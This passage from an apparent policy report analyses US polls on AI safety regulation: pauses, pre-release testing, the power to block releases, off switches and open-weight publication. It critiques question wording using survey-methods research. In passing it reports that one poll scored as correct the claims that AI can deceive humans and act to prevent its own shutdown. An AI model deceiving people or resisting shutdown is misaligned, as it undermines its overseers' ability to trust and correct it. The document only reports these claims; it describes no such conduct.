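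Respondents also rated a list of reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Two-thirds thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. If the firm asked the questions in the order it presents them, respondents rated these reasons before giving their overall position. Thinking about extinction could have made them more cautious, but they had also considered the prospect of ending disease and scarcity.

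In another part of the survey, people could support as many approaches as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so roughly a third or more must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause followed by strict rules. It is harder to reconcile the answers of people who work in AI, who supported heavy regulation more than any other approach even though 52% supported unrestricted development. At least a few of them must have supported both. Because people didn't have to choose between policies, a high figure may show only that they find a policy acceptable.

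Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. On superhuman AI, 72% of high scorers were in the cautious group, compared with 49% of low scorers. Part of this gap may come from the test's questions rather than from general knowledge of AI. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe those things score higher and also have a reason to be cautious. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were overrepresented among those who wanted development to continue.

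### Slowing down without a condition

Many more pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development than about proof of safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This fits AIPI's result that the ban loses when people can choose something milder. But people who want to slow development don't necessarily want to set a condition for going ahead, such as a safety test. They might just want a fixed delay so that workers can adjust.

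Questions about speed also help show how undecided people answer when a poll doesn't let them stay undecided. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In September, AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, saying "too fast", but almost nobody was undecided and 35% gave one of the other two answers, compared with 21% in Pew's survey.

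If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like everyone else, 75% (63/84) would have said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found 64%, which suggests that undecided people mostly say the pace is fine or too slow when they have to answer. This is only a rough check, because the polls were seven months apart and worded differently. Excluding undecided people from AIPI's results could mislead in the same way, because it also assumes they would divide like the rest. If most of the 34% who were unsure in January 2025 had leaned towards no regulation, the ban's true lead would have been much smaller than 73% to 27%.

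### Agreeing that AI should be under control

Support for a safety condition is highest on a different kind of question. In June 2026, AIPI asked whether people agreed that companies should hold off on building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Overall, 82% agreed, 8% disagreed and 10% weren't sure. Agreement was 84% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 79% among independents. It rose with age, from 76% of voters under 35 to 91% of those 65 and over.

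AIPI gave respondents one statement and no competing view. Survey researchers have long found that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them, especially on unfamiliar subjects, which is known as acquiescence. The statement was also hard to reject, because disagreeing seems to mean letting companies build machines they can't control. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing clearly fit the view of someone who thinks that such machines are decades away, or that the rule would merely let China build them first.

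The two neighbouring items have the same weakness. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In the other, 84% agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A voter who accepted the risk but distrusted Congress could only agree or disagree with both claims together.

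Bryson Gillette's survey gives a rough idea of how much the question format matters. Given less cautious options, 64% still said they wanted superhuman AI never, or only once it is confirmed safe. Presumably all of them would agree with AIPI's statement. The other 18 points of AIPI's 82% may come largely from people's tendency to agree with statements and the lack of alternatives, although the surveys were eight months apart and AIPI polled likely voters. A better test would give half the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans without first showing that they can control it. If 30% agreed with that, some of the 82% would clearly have agreed with either statement.

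At least 61% of the June sample agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban over guardrails. These answers may be consistent, because the ban would stop every system more powerful than today's, while the statement concerns only systems smarter than humans. A voter can want guardrails now and a halt later, at a point she thinks is far off.

Read literally, the statement would also rule out openly releasing any AI smarter than humans, because a developer can't control the copies that other people run. Few respondents probably had that in mind. In a question about machines smarter than people, "control" suggests keeping the machine obedient to its makers. A developer could achieve that and still have no say over how other people use the downloaded weights.

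## Polls on testing before release and the power to block it

When AIPI offered safety rules as an alternative, two-thirds of the voters who had chosen a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation stopped choosing the ban. Pollsters have asked many times about one such rule, testing before release, and support ranged from 59% to 89% in 2025 and 2026. Respondents agreed much less about who should judge whether a model is safe. None of the pollsters asked what a developer may do with the weights of a model that passes.

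### AIPI's eight questions

In its June 2026 survey, AIPI asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Respondents chose between two approaches in five of them, and said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal in the other three.

| Oversight option | Distinctive wording | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Share of the decided for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
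| Government testing for national-security risks | "let government experts test" | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| Government-led standards, not company-led ones | Companies "understand the technology best" | 62% | 24% | 72% |
| Required review, not voluntary review | "required to submit them" | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| A formal review process | "just like other products that could affect public safety" | 65% | 19% | 77% |
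| Formal review, not light-touch oversight | "similar to how new drugs are reviewed" | 68% | 20% | 77% |
| A focus on safety review, not on AI opportunity | "if released without review" | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests | "cannot be weaponized by bad actors" | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Guardrails, not "no regulation" | "No regulation" | 78% | 8% | 91% |

Six of the eight questions are about a check before release, and the other two are about standards and guardrails. The 78% at the top is high in good part because having no rules at all is unpopular.

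None of the eight clearly gives officials the power to keep a model off the market. Required review would make companies submit their models, but AIPI did not say what would happen to a model that did badly. The comparison with new drugs comes closest, because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, but AIPI left respondents to make that connection themselves.

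A compulsory policy was more popular than a cooperative one. A bill that would force companies to run tests had 71% support, compared with 59% for testing that AIPI described as something the government was already doing with the companies. The gap was 16 points among Democrats, 13 among independents and 7 among Republicans. Part of the reason may be that the bill had the companies run the tests, while "the federal government" in June 2026 meant the Trump administration. But Democrats also chose government-led standards over company-led ones by 67% to 23%, so they accepted a government role when the companies were the only alternative.

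The arguments AIPI supplied seem to have had little effect on the answers. AIPI gave respondents arguments from both sides before asking about a formal review process and gave none when asking about required and voluntary review, but the results were almost the same. Perhaps the arguments offset each other, or few people weighed them.

### One author for every version

The AI Policy Institute concluded that support for oversight "persists across question framings" and always wins "by at least 5 to 2". Even the narrowest margin, 59% to 23%, is slightly better than that ratio. It is less certain that support persists across framings, because one organisation wrote all eight versions of the question and varied only some parts of it.

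The objections to oversight were nearly always about red tape, slower innovation or too much government control. The arguments for it included the risk of cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. No version had an opponent argue that a review might keep a useful medical tool from patients, that officials might use it to punish companies they dislike, or that a government office might lack the skill to recognise a dangerous model.

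The same people also answered all eight questions. If AIPI asked them in the published order, the first six came one after another, and respondents had read about bioweapons by the third. Someone who has just supported government testing may also want to sound consistent. So the eight results are more like one repeated measurement than eight separate tests.

A better test would show each version of the question to a different random part of the sample. Verasight, a commercial polling firm, did this in June 2026 when it asked about a plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), support was 69% when the question credited the plan to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. The overall drop is within the margin of error, but naming Sanders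 probably did lower support among Republicans. AIPI never tested a similar wording change in a question about review before release.

The institute's summary also understates some variation. A heading in its report reads that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The chart below it omits five of the eight questions, on which Republican support was between 61% and 65%. Age made a larger difference. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

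An opponent of regulation might have written different questions, but the industry's own polling provides little basis for comparison. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) has no question on testing before release. It focuses on whether the country should have one national AI policy or 50 state ones, and 71% chose the national policy. Morning Consult asked again after a dozen more questions, nearly all focused on the drawbacks of state laws, and 75% chose the national policy.

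That 4-point rise suggests that a sponsor's arguments can move people only a little within one interview, though opinion on AI testing could be easier to change. The choice of subject had a much bigger effect on what TechNet could announce, because it could report that voters wanted a single national policy without finding out whether they wanted that policy to include compulsory tests.

Sponsors who want stricter rules have obtained even larger majorities than AIPI. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults in which 76% said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before public release, 12% said they should not and 12% were unsure. Of all these polls, this one came closest to asking about release "only once proven safe", but respondents heard no argument against the idea, and the question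 printed just before it asked whether people might use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November survey of 2,257 likely voters, 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national standards before releasing new models, and 7% would let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough.

A survey by CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, found in August 2025 that about eight in ten Americans favoured testing AI before its release, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Support had hardly changed since 2024. AIPI was therefore right that a majority favours testing however a pollster describes it. Its eight questions are weaker evidence of how large that majority is, and they can't show how an objection unfamiliar to respondents would affect support.

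### From testing to blocking

Verasight asked 1,690 adults directly about the power to stop a release in a survey on June 18 and 19, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) rounds support for letting the federal government block a release to 80%. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 3 or 4 points on independent review and on blocking.

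These questions had no "not sure" option. Among those who took a side in AIPI's poll, 75% preferred required review to voluntary review and 85% supported the testing bill. Excluding unsure respondents closes much of the gap between AIPI's results and Verasight's 89%, and the lack of any opposing argument may explain the rest.

The same respondents were far less certain when Verasight gave them the option of having no opinion. At the time, the government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over the safety of one of the company's new models. Asked whom they trusted more to determine "whether the model is safe", 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

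The 56% of Americans may still have had a real view on testing, since people can want safety checks without knowing the facts of a particular case. But their support is for a general rule, and most had not followed the first prominent case in which such a rule would have mattered.

Verasight also asked whether, in disputes generally, the government should have the final say on safety "even if AI companies disagree", or the companies should because they understand the technology better. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Since 80% had supported a power to block, at least 31% of all adults supported that power without saying that the government should generally have the final say.

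The two answers are compatible because the questions described different situations. Verasight asked about blocking a system that "is found to pose a risk", which assumes that the risk has already been established. People can agree that officials may stop such a system without trusting them very much. The question about disputes concerned a model that a tester thinks is dangerous and its developer does not. Support for acting on such a disagreement is probably nearer to 49% than to 80%, although the "not sure" option accounts for some of the difference. Verasight also set no minimum for the risk, and almost any AI system poses some.

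### Republicans and the power to delay

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI safeguards, paid Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that, when offered three approaches, 71% chose independent security testing "required by law", 17% chose voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% chose release without any testing standards. The margin of error was 4 points.

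AIPI got almost the same result a month later. Among Republicans in its sample who took a side, 72% preferred required to voluntary review. The tester was the government in AIPI's question and an independent body in Morning Consult's, so the similar results suggest that Republicans cared more about whether testing was required than about who did it. But the samples were too small to rule out a modest preference for one tester.

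Naming President Trump may have raised support for government testing. Morning Consult told respondents that he was considering a plan to let the government test advanced systems before release, and 77% supported it, with 13% opposed. In AIPI's poll, 65% of Republicans supported government testing and 18% opposed it, after reading a question that included a criticism of it and did not mention Trump. Morning Consult had also just asked respondents how worried they were that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments would exploit AI, which may have raised support too.

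Morning Consult asked whether the government should have the authority to delay the release of a new AI system if "national security experts" had determined that it posed "a serious cybersecurity or biological threat". The delay would last until the company had dealt with the threat. Among respondents, 81% said yes, 8% said no and 10% were not sure. Verasight's question also assumed that a danger had already been found, but it described a much broader power, which covered any risk and had no stated end. Support was about 80% for both.

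Another question in the same survey deserves more suspicion. Morning Consult asked how the government should approach "risky AI systems" and offered three answers:

- require a safety review like the FDA's evaluation of new medicines (50%)
- require government approval that a system is safe and secure before its release (41%)
- neither (9%)

Together, the first two answers show 91% of Republicans choosing some form of government control over the release of AI. The two options are close to being the same, since the FDA's evaluation of a medicine ends in a decision on whether to approve it. The split between 50% and 41% may mean only that some people liked the familiar example. Calling the systems "risky" at the start also made doing nothing sound careless.

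"Neither" was the only answer available to Republicans who wanted voluntary testing, no rules, or private auditors with no government role, and to those who didn't know. Two questions earlier, 29% of the same respondents had chosen voluntary testing or no testing standards. Only 9% now chose "neither", so at least 20% of the sample rejected compulsory testing and then picked one of two kinds of government control. Some may have changed their minds, but more probably they chose the answer they objected to least. The 71% support for required testing is the better guide to what Republicans wanted, because that question offered two real alternatives.

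### Polls that name a cost

Majority support for safety rules means more when respondents know the rules might slow AI development. Gallup asked about this trade-off in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned mainly with keeping America technologically ahead. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted development "as quickly as possible", even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure.

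Gallup's question was fairer than most on the subject because each option had a drawback. Its sponsor, which was interested in competition, also had no obvious reason to encourage caution. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about hackers stealing medical records would have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons. The word "maintain" also suggests rules that already exist. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and neither option was specific to testing before release.

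Quinnipiac University, whose polling isn't sponsored by any party to the dispute, asked a similar question of 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Among those with an opinion, support was 91%, compared with 90% for safety rules in Gallup's poll. The question doesn't specify whether the standards would be independent of the companies, the government or both, or whether a company would have to meet them before release.

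Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the day before Quinnipiac published the poll, President Trump announced that AI companies would voluntarily submit to third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. The majority who favored *requiring* standards supported something stricter than that deal, though the interviews ended before the announcement.

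Most Americans may not object to slower AI development, which both polls presented as a drawback. In the same month as Quinnipiac's poll, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. People with these views would take "even if it slows down AI development" as a second reason to say yes.

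To test what respondents would give up for safety, a poll would have to name something they could lose. It could mention falling behind China, and the public split when Politico asked about slowing down if that were the result. It could also mention losing a product, such as a cheaper assistant or a free model that a small business could run itself. Neither Gallup nor Quinnipiac mentioned any such loss.

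### Who should decide that a model is safe

Independent experts rank first in polls that include them. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release and allowed more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI and found a similar order. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth.

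In Verasight's poll, 49% chose the government, but the only alternative offered was the companies. Had independent experts been an option, some of the 49%, and some of the 35% who were unsure, would presumably have chosen them. Experts can test a model, but blocking its release takes legal authority, so people can consistently want scientists to do the testing and officials to enforce the result.

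Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison, where the average was 54%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability panel in early 2026 and found that 52% thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

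*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of voters wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51% wanted the same for the federal government. People can give companies responsibility without trusting them, perhaps because they think whoever makes a dangerous product should answer for it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

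RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults covered in the most detail which institutions people would trust to manage AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10. RAND then asked respondents whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

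"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, which is plausible, since the survey offered no "don't know" option. It could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, and the responses don't show which people meant. More than half of those who chose a form of oversight picked one of the partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues estimated how the importance people placed on monitoring related to their odds of choosing an institution instead of "none of the above", holding age, income, sex and views on China and American leadership constant. Each extra point on the 10-point scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% (a coefficient of 0.208), so five points nearly tripled them. Few such partnerships exist yet. The odds rose by about 12% per point for the US government and fell by about 9% for private firms.

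The phrase "manage and operate" describes running an AI system, which is a different job from certifying that it is safe. RAND's results show which kind of organisation people want in charge of powerful AI, but they are weaker evidence on who people think should decide whether a company may release a model.

### What these rules would mean for open weights

Once Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, passed a required test or received official approval, its developer could publish the weights. Other rules apply for as long as anyone uses the model, and a developer cannot follow them after giving away copies.

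| Rule | Support | Could Heron's developer publish the weights and still comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 71% (AIPI) | Yes, after the tests |
| Independent review before deployment | 89% (Verasight) | Yes, after the review |
| Government power to block a system that poses a risk | 80% (Verasight) | Yes, unless officials use the power |
| Government audits of AI in use, with required fixes | 78% (CISSM) | No, because it cannot fix other people's copies |
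| Safety monitoring of the most capable systems | 78% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10 (Sargent and colleagues) | No, if monitoring must cover every copy |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% (AIPI) | Not by any means within its own control |
| Security to keep foreign governments from obtaining AI technology | 70% (AIPI) | No, because those governments can download the model |

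The respondents were not asked about published weights, so this table doesn't show whether Americans would accept open release after a test, as the top rows might suggest, or forbid it, as the bottom rows might. Most of them were probably thinking of a product like ChatGPT, which a company runs and can fix, monitor and switch off. Ruth, the voter who wants powerful models tested and then published, might have supported every rule in the table without noticing that the last four would prevent the publication she wants.

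Whether each rule would work for open models also depends on its details. AIPI's security question was about "proprietary" technology, so an official could decide that the rule did not apply to a model whose developer planned to give it away. Its off-switch question did not specify a mechanism. AIPI's report lists several that researchers have discussed, including limits on specialised computer chips, withdrawal of customers' access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre. Withdrawing access would not stop anyone from running a downloaded copy. Controls on chips or electricity might still stop the largest open models, which need powerful hardware, but they would have to cover every place where someone runs one.

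A power to delay release "until those risks are addressed", which 81% of Republicans supported, could also delay an open model for longer than a closed one with the same test result. Suppose examiners found that Heron could help someone make a virus. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could add a filter and release Heron a few weeks later. To publish the weights, it would have to convince the examiners that nobody could restore the ability with further training, which could delay release indefinitely.

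The bill that AIPI described in June would require tests "to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors". Like AIPI's guardrails, this requirement could amount to a ban on publishing powerful models, depending on how strictly officials applied it. The 71% who supported the bill could not have known how strict officials would be.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by people is also the danger that opponents of open release stress most. But a voter who fears misuse could want either a ban on publishing powerful models or a system that tests models for that danger and allows the release of those found harmless.

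In June, AIPI asked about a formal review of "the most advanced AI models" without mentioning an exemption for open-weight models like the one the White House adopted in August. The 65% who supported the review could include people who would have welcomed such an exemption and people who would have thought it made the review pointless.

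## How far the answers reveal policy preferences

When AIPI asked people about open-sourcing powerful models in May 2024, 71% answered yes or no, though most had probably never thought about it before. Some of those answers may have been lasting opinions and others reactions to the few sentences AIPI had just supplied, but the published percentages don't distinguish between them. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell the two apart. Their tests suggest that the polls on testing before release reveal a real preference, while the polls on open release reveal much less.

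### Opinions made on the spot

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined survey answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random.

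Perhaps people had simply changed their minds. But if opinions drift gradually, people's answers from 1956 should match their answers from 1958 better than those from 1960, and Converse found that they matched about equally well. On one question, whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business, the answers fitted a very simple model. A minority held a firm view and never moved, while everyone else answered at random each time. If a fraction s of people hold firm views and the rest toss a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

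s + (1 − s)/2.

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would be answering at random. Most questions fitted the model less well, so 0.3 is only a rough estimate.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions also produce unstable answers. A respondent might have one firm view about publishing a chatbot and another about publishing a model that can design a virus. If a pollster asks about "powerful" AI, the answer depends on which of the two the respondent pictures that day.

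*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarises John Zaller's view in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people average across whatever considerations are on their minds when they answer. The answer is a real judgment, but people could give a different one next month if they had other considerations in mind.

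Suppose a man has ten thoughts that bear on open release, five in favour and five against, and answers according to the majority of whichever three come to mind. He is as likely to say yes as no. Now suppose the question fills one of the three places with biological weapons. He says yes only if both of the other thoughts are favourable, and the chance of that is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. None of his ten thoughts has changed. (A question that gives both sides may fill a second place with an argument in favour, but only if he finds it as memorable.)

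Random answering can't explain most of the May 2024 result. People who answer at random split evenly, and only 15% of the sample said yes, so random answers can account for at most 15 of the 56 points that said no. At least 41% of the sample had some reason for saying no. Zaller's account suggests that they may have gotten that reason from the paragraph AIPI had shown them a few seconds earlier. If so, their answers are a fair judgment of that paragraph but a poor forecast of what they would say after a month of hearing both campaigns.

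People also have little to say about related subjects. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports on 1,087 adults who answered questions aloud in spring 2026 instead of ticking boxes. Most had little to say about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the other companies listed because they did not know enough to tell them apart, even though these companies are in the news far more often than model weights.

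Public opinion as a whole can still be steady when individuals' answers are not. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that has asked 11 new Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. The daily averages vary a lot because each covers only 11 people, but the average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30, which ended in late May 2026. Support seems to have risen slowly until about April 2025 and then fallen. Jones never asked the same person twice, so the figures don't show how many people would repeat their answers. They do show that a question with fixed wording can track gradual change in the whole public, which the polls on open release have never done.

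### What "don't know" changes

In May 2024, 29% of AIPI's respondents said they didn't know whether to open-source powerful models. Many other pollsters would have recorded no such answers, because they would not have offered the option. Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, only 11% of which had an "I don't know" option.

People who lack an opinion often give one when asked. George Bishop and colleagues reported in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) that about a third of the people they interviewed in the Cincinnati area gave a view on the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. More recently, as Dreksler and colleagues note, 12% of respondents told the polling firm Ipsos that they knew at least a fair amount about a politician Ipsos had made up.

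When a survey offers a "don't know" option, how many people choose it depends on how demanding the question is. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, between 10% and 13% said "don't know" when asked about a statement that AI or robots should be carefully managed. Between 23% and 26% said so when asked how good American or Chinese AI research was compared with other countries'. AIPI's 29% is slightly higher, which is about what one would expect for a policy that people had just learned existed.

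Some people who answer "don't know" do have an opinion, though. Jon Krosnick and colleagues, in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), found little sign that offering the option made the remaining answers more reliable. They concluded that many people choose it to save effort and would have reported a meaningful view if pressed. If so, some of AIPI's 29% had a leaning that the poll didn't record.

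Leaving out a "no opinion" option matters less when the majority is large. Suppose a poll offers only "favour" and "oppose" and finds 79% to 20%, but 29% of the sample had no view and split evenly. Removing them leaves about 64% in favour and 6% opposed, which is still a majority. If the poll had found 55% to 45%, the same correction would leave about 40% to 30%, and supporters would no longer be a majority of the public. Polls on testing before release resemble the first case. But it is doubtful that people without a view split evenly when one answer sounds safer than the other, as "require safety tests" does.

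### Answers after a briefing

Pollsters can reduce the problem by informing people before asking them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this in its August 2025 survey, the source of the finding that eight in ten support testing AI before release. The 1,202 adults surveyed spent about 20 minutes going through background, proposals and arguments. The full questionnaire, in the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows that the testing proposal was narrower and stricter than the eight-in-ten finding suggests.

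The proposal was narrower because it covered only AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The tests would check whether a program broke rules, was biased, or had weak privacy or security. The briefing mentioned that bad actors might use AI to attack power grids, but set such long-term dangers aside before introducing the proposal. The proposal was also stricter because a program that failed the tests "would not be approved for general use", so respondents were judging official approval as well as testing.

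Each respondent rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation.

| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their rivals | For | 84% | 40% |
| AI errors have already done lasting harm, including false accusations of fraud | For | 84% | 47% |
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | For | 83% | 39% |
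| Companies have used AI to harm customers, such as by rejecting insurance claims | For | 82% | 45% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | For | 77% | 33% |
| Officials could build their own political bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 25% |
| Industry can test faster than the government, and perhaps as well | Against | 64% | 22% |
| The law already makes companies liable for harm | Against | 62% | 20% |
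| So much caution would raise costs and hurt innovation | Against | 60% | 20% |
| Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will fix problems | Against | 59% | 19% |

Most people found the arguments on both sides convincing. The warning about cutting corners was accepted by 84% and the one about biased officials by 69%. These shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% must have accepted both. Zaller described this mixture of conflicting considerations, and here the respondents had all of them in view at once.

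They then gave their final verdict on the proposal, and on two others that would support it.

| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before general use, with no approval for programs that fail | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of programs already in use, with required fixes | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how companies trained their AI | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |

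None of AIPI's eight questions on oversight mentioned the objections that officials might abuse a review or carry it out badly. The Maryland respondents read both objections and most found them convincing, but four in five still wanted the tests. This is the best evidence in any of these polls that people can still support a safety condition after reading a serious argument against it. Support was also stable, at 81% in an earlier survey in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

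Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefing and the arguments for balance, but the material still favoured supporters in some ways. The briefing introduced the proposal as a "preventative approach" like the one for new drugs, and the supporting arguments included vivid stories of people evicted from their homes or refused treatment, while the opposing arguments were about costs and principles. The survey also had no control group that answered the final question without the briefing, so it can't show whether or how the information changed opinion.

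Republicans found every argument against the tests more convincing than Democrats did, but favoured the tests slightly more. Independents found nine of the ten arguments less convincing than either party did, and matched Democrats on the tenth. Some of these differences may therefore reflect how readily people agree with whatever they read, and this may explain the low figure for independents as much as their views on AI do.

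The survey included no proposal on publishing model weights. Its method would suit the subject well, because a two-minute briefing could cover details that a yes-or-no question has to leave out.

### What happens when the wording changes

Swapping one term for another in a survey question often doesn't change people's answers. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave people one of three versions of a statement that "AI", "robots", or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports that average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point on the answer scale, which could easily be due to chance. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between two polls.

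People distinguished between the terms, even though changing them made little difference to agreement that the technology should be carefully managed. In another experiment in the same survey, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" produced different answers in nine cases out of ten when people were asked which technologies used them. (Dreksler and colleagues mistakenly attach the finding of little difference to this question.) People simply had no reason to want one of these technologies managed less carefully than another. Also, 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, which left little room for a change of term to show any effect. The result doesn't show that swapping "open source" for "open weights" would also make little difference, since "open" and "source" have pleasant or puzzling associations of their own and the policy is far more contested.

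Adding an argument to the question has had modest effects. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on some AI research, YouGov found 58–61% in favour of a pause and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a similar question but included the view of technology leaders who disagreed with the letter. It also described the signatories as "some" technology leaders, while one YouGov version had said more than 1,000. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed.

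The counterargument may not be the cause of the gap between the two polls. Rethink Priorities also used a different panel and recorded 20% of respondents as neutral. One version of YouGov's question included an opposing statement too, and support was 60%, about the same as in the other versions. In both polls, a clear majority of those who took a side were in favour (67% in one and 74% in the other), which matters more than the gap between them.

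Changing the answer options can affect the results far more. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists a poll by AIPI and YouGov in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to speed it up. Public First also let people say that development should continue at about the same pace, and 39% chose that answer, while 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose speeding up. The polls were separate, but the middle answer seems to have drawn almost entirely from people who would otherwise have chosen slowing down. If adding an option to publish models after testing had the same effect on AIPI's open-source question, most of the people choosing it would come from the 56% who said no.

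Answers can also change when a question moves from the general to the specific. Slingshot Strategies' respondents were mostly wary of AI in war when asked about it in the abstract. In the next question, they were told that the American military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and more of them supported it than opposed it. Because the specific question also included a claimed benefit, it is hard to know whether the detail or the persuasion changed the answers.

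Support can also fall when a question states a trade-off. Axios reports that in Fathom's 2026 survey, support for international cooperation on AI dropped from 47% to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to cede control. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, people first rated 20 principles, then reconsidered them with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between pairs of competing principles. With no trade-off stated, 83% wanted to slow the development of human-level AI until its risks were better understood. When asked to choose between international coordination of such AI and full American control, people split 49% to 41%.

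Other drawbacks had little effect on answers in the same survey. Verifying that AI meets standards remained important to 86% "even if it slows innovation", and holding companies accountable remained important to 87% even if it exposed them to lawsuits. Respondents were swayed by a loss of national control but not by burdens on companies, perhaps because few expected to bear those burdens themselves. The same people answered in a fixed order, so some of the changes could come from reflection or fatigue, and Fathom would have needed random assignment to rule this out.

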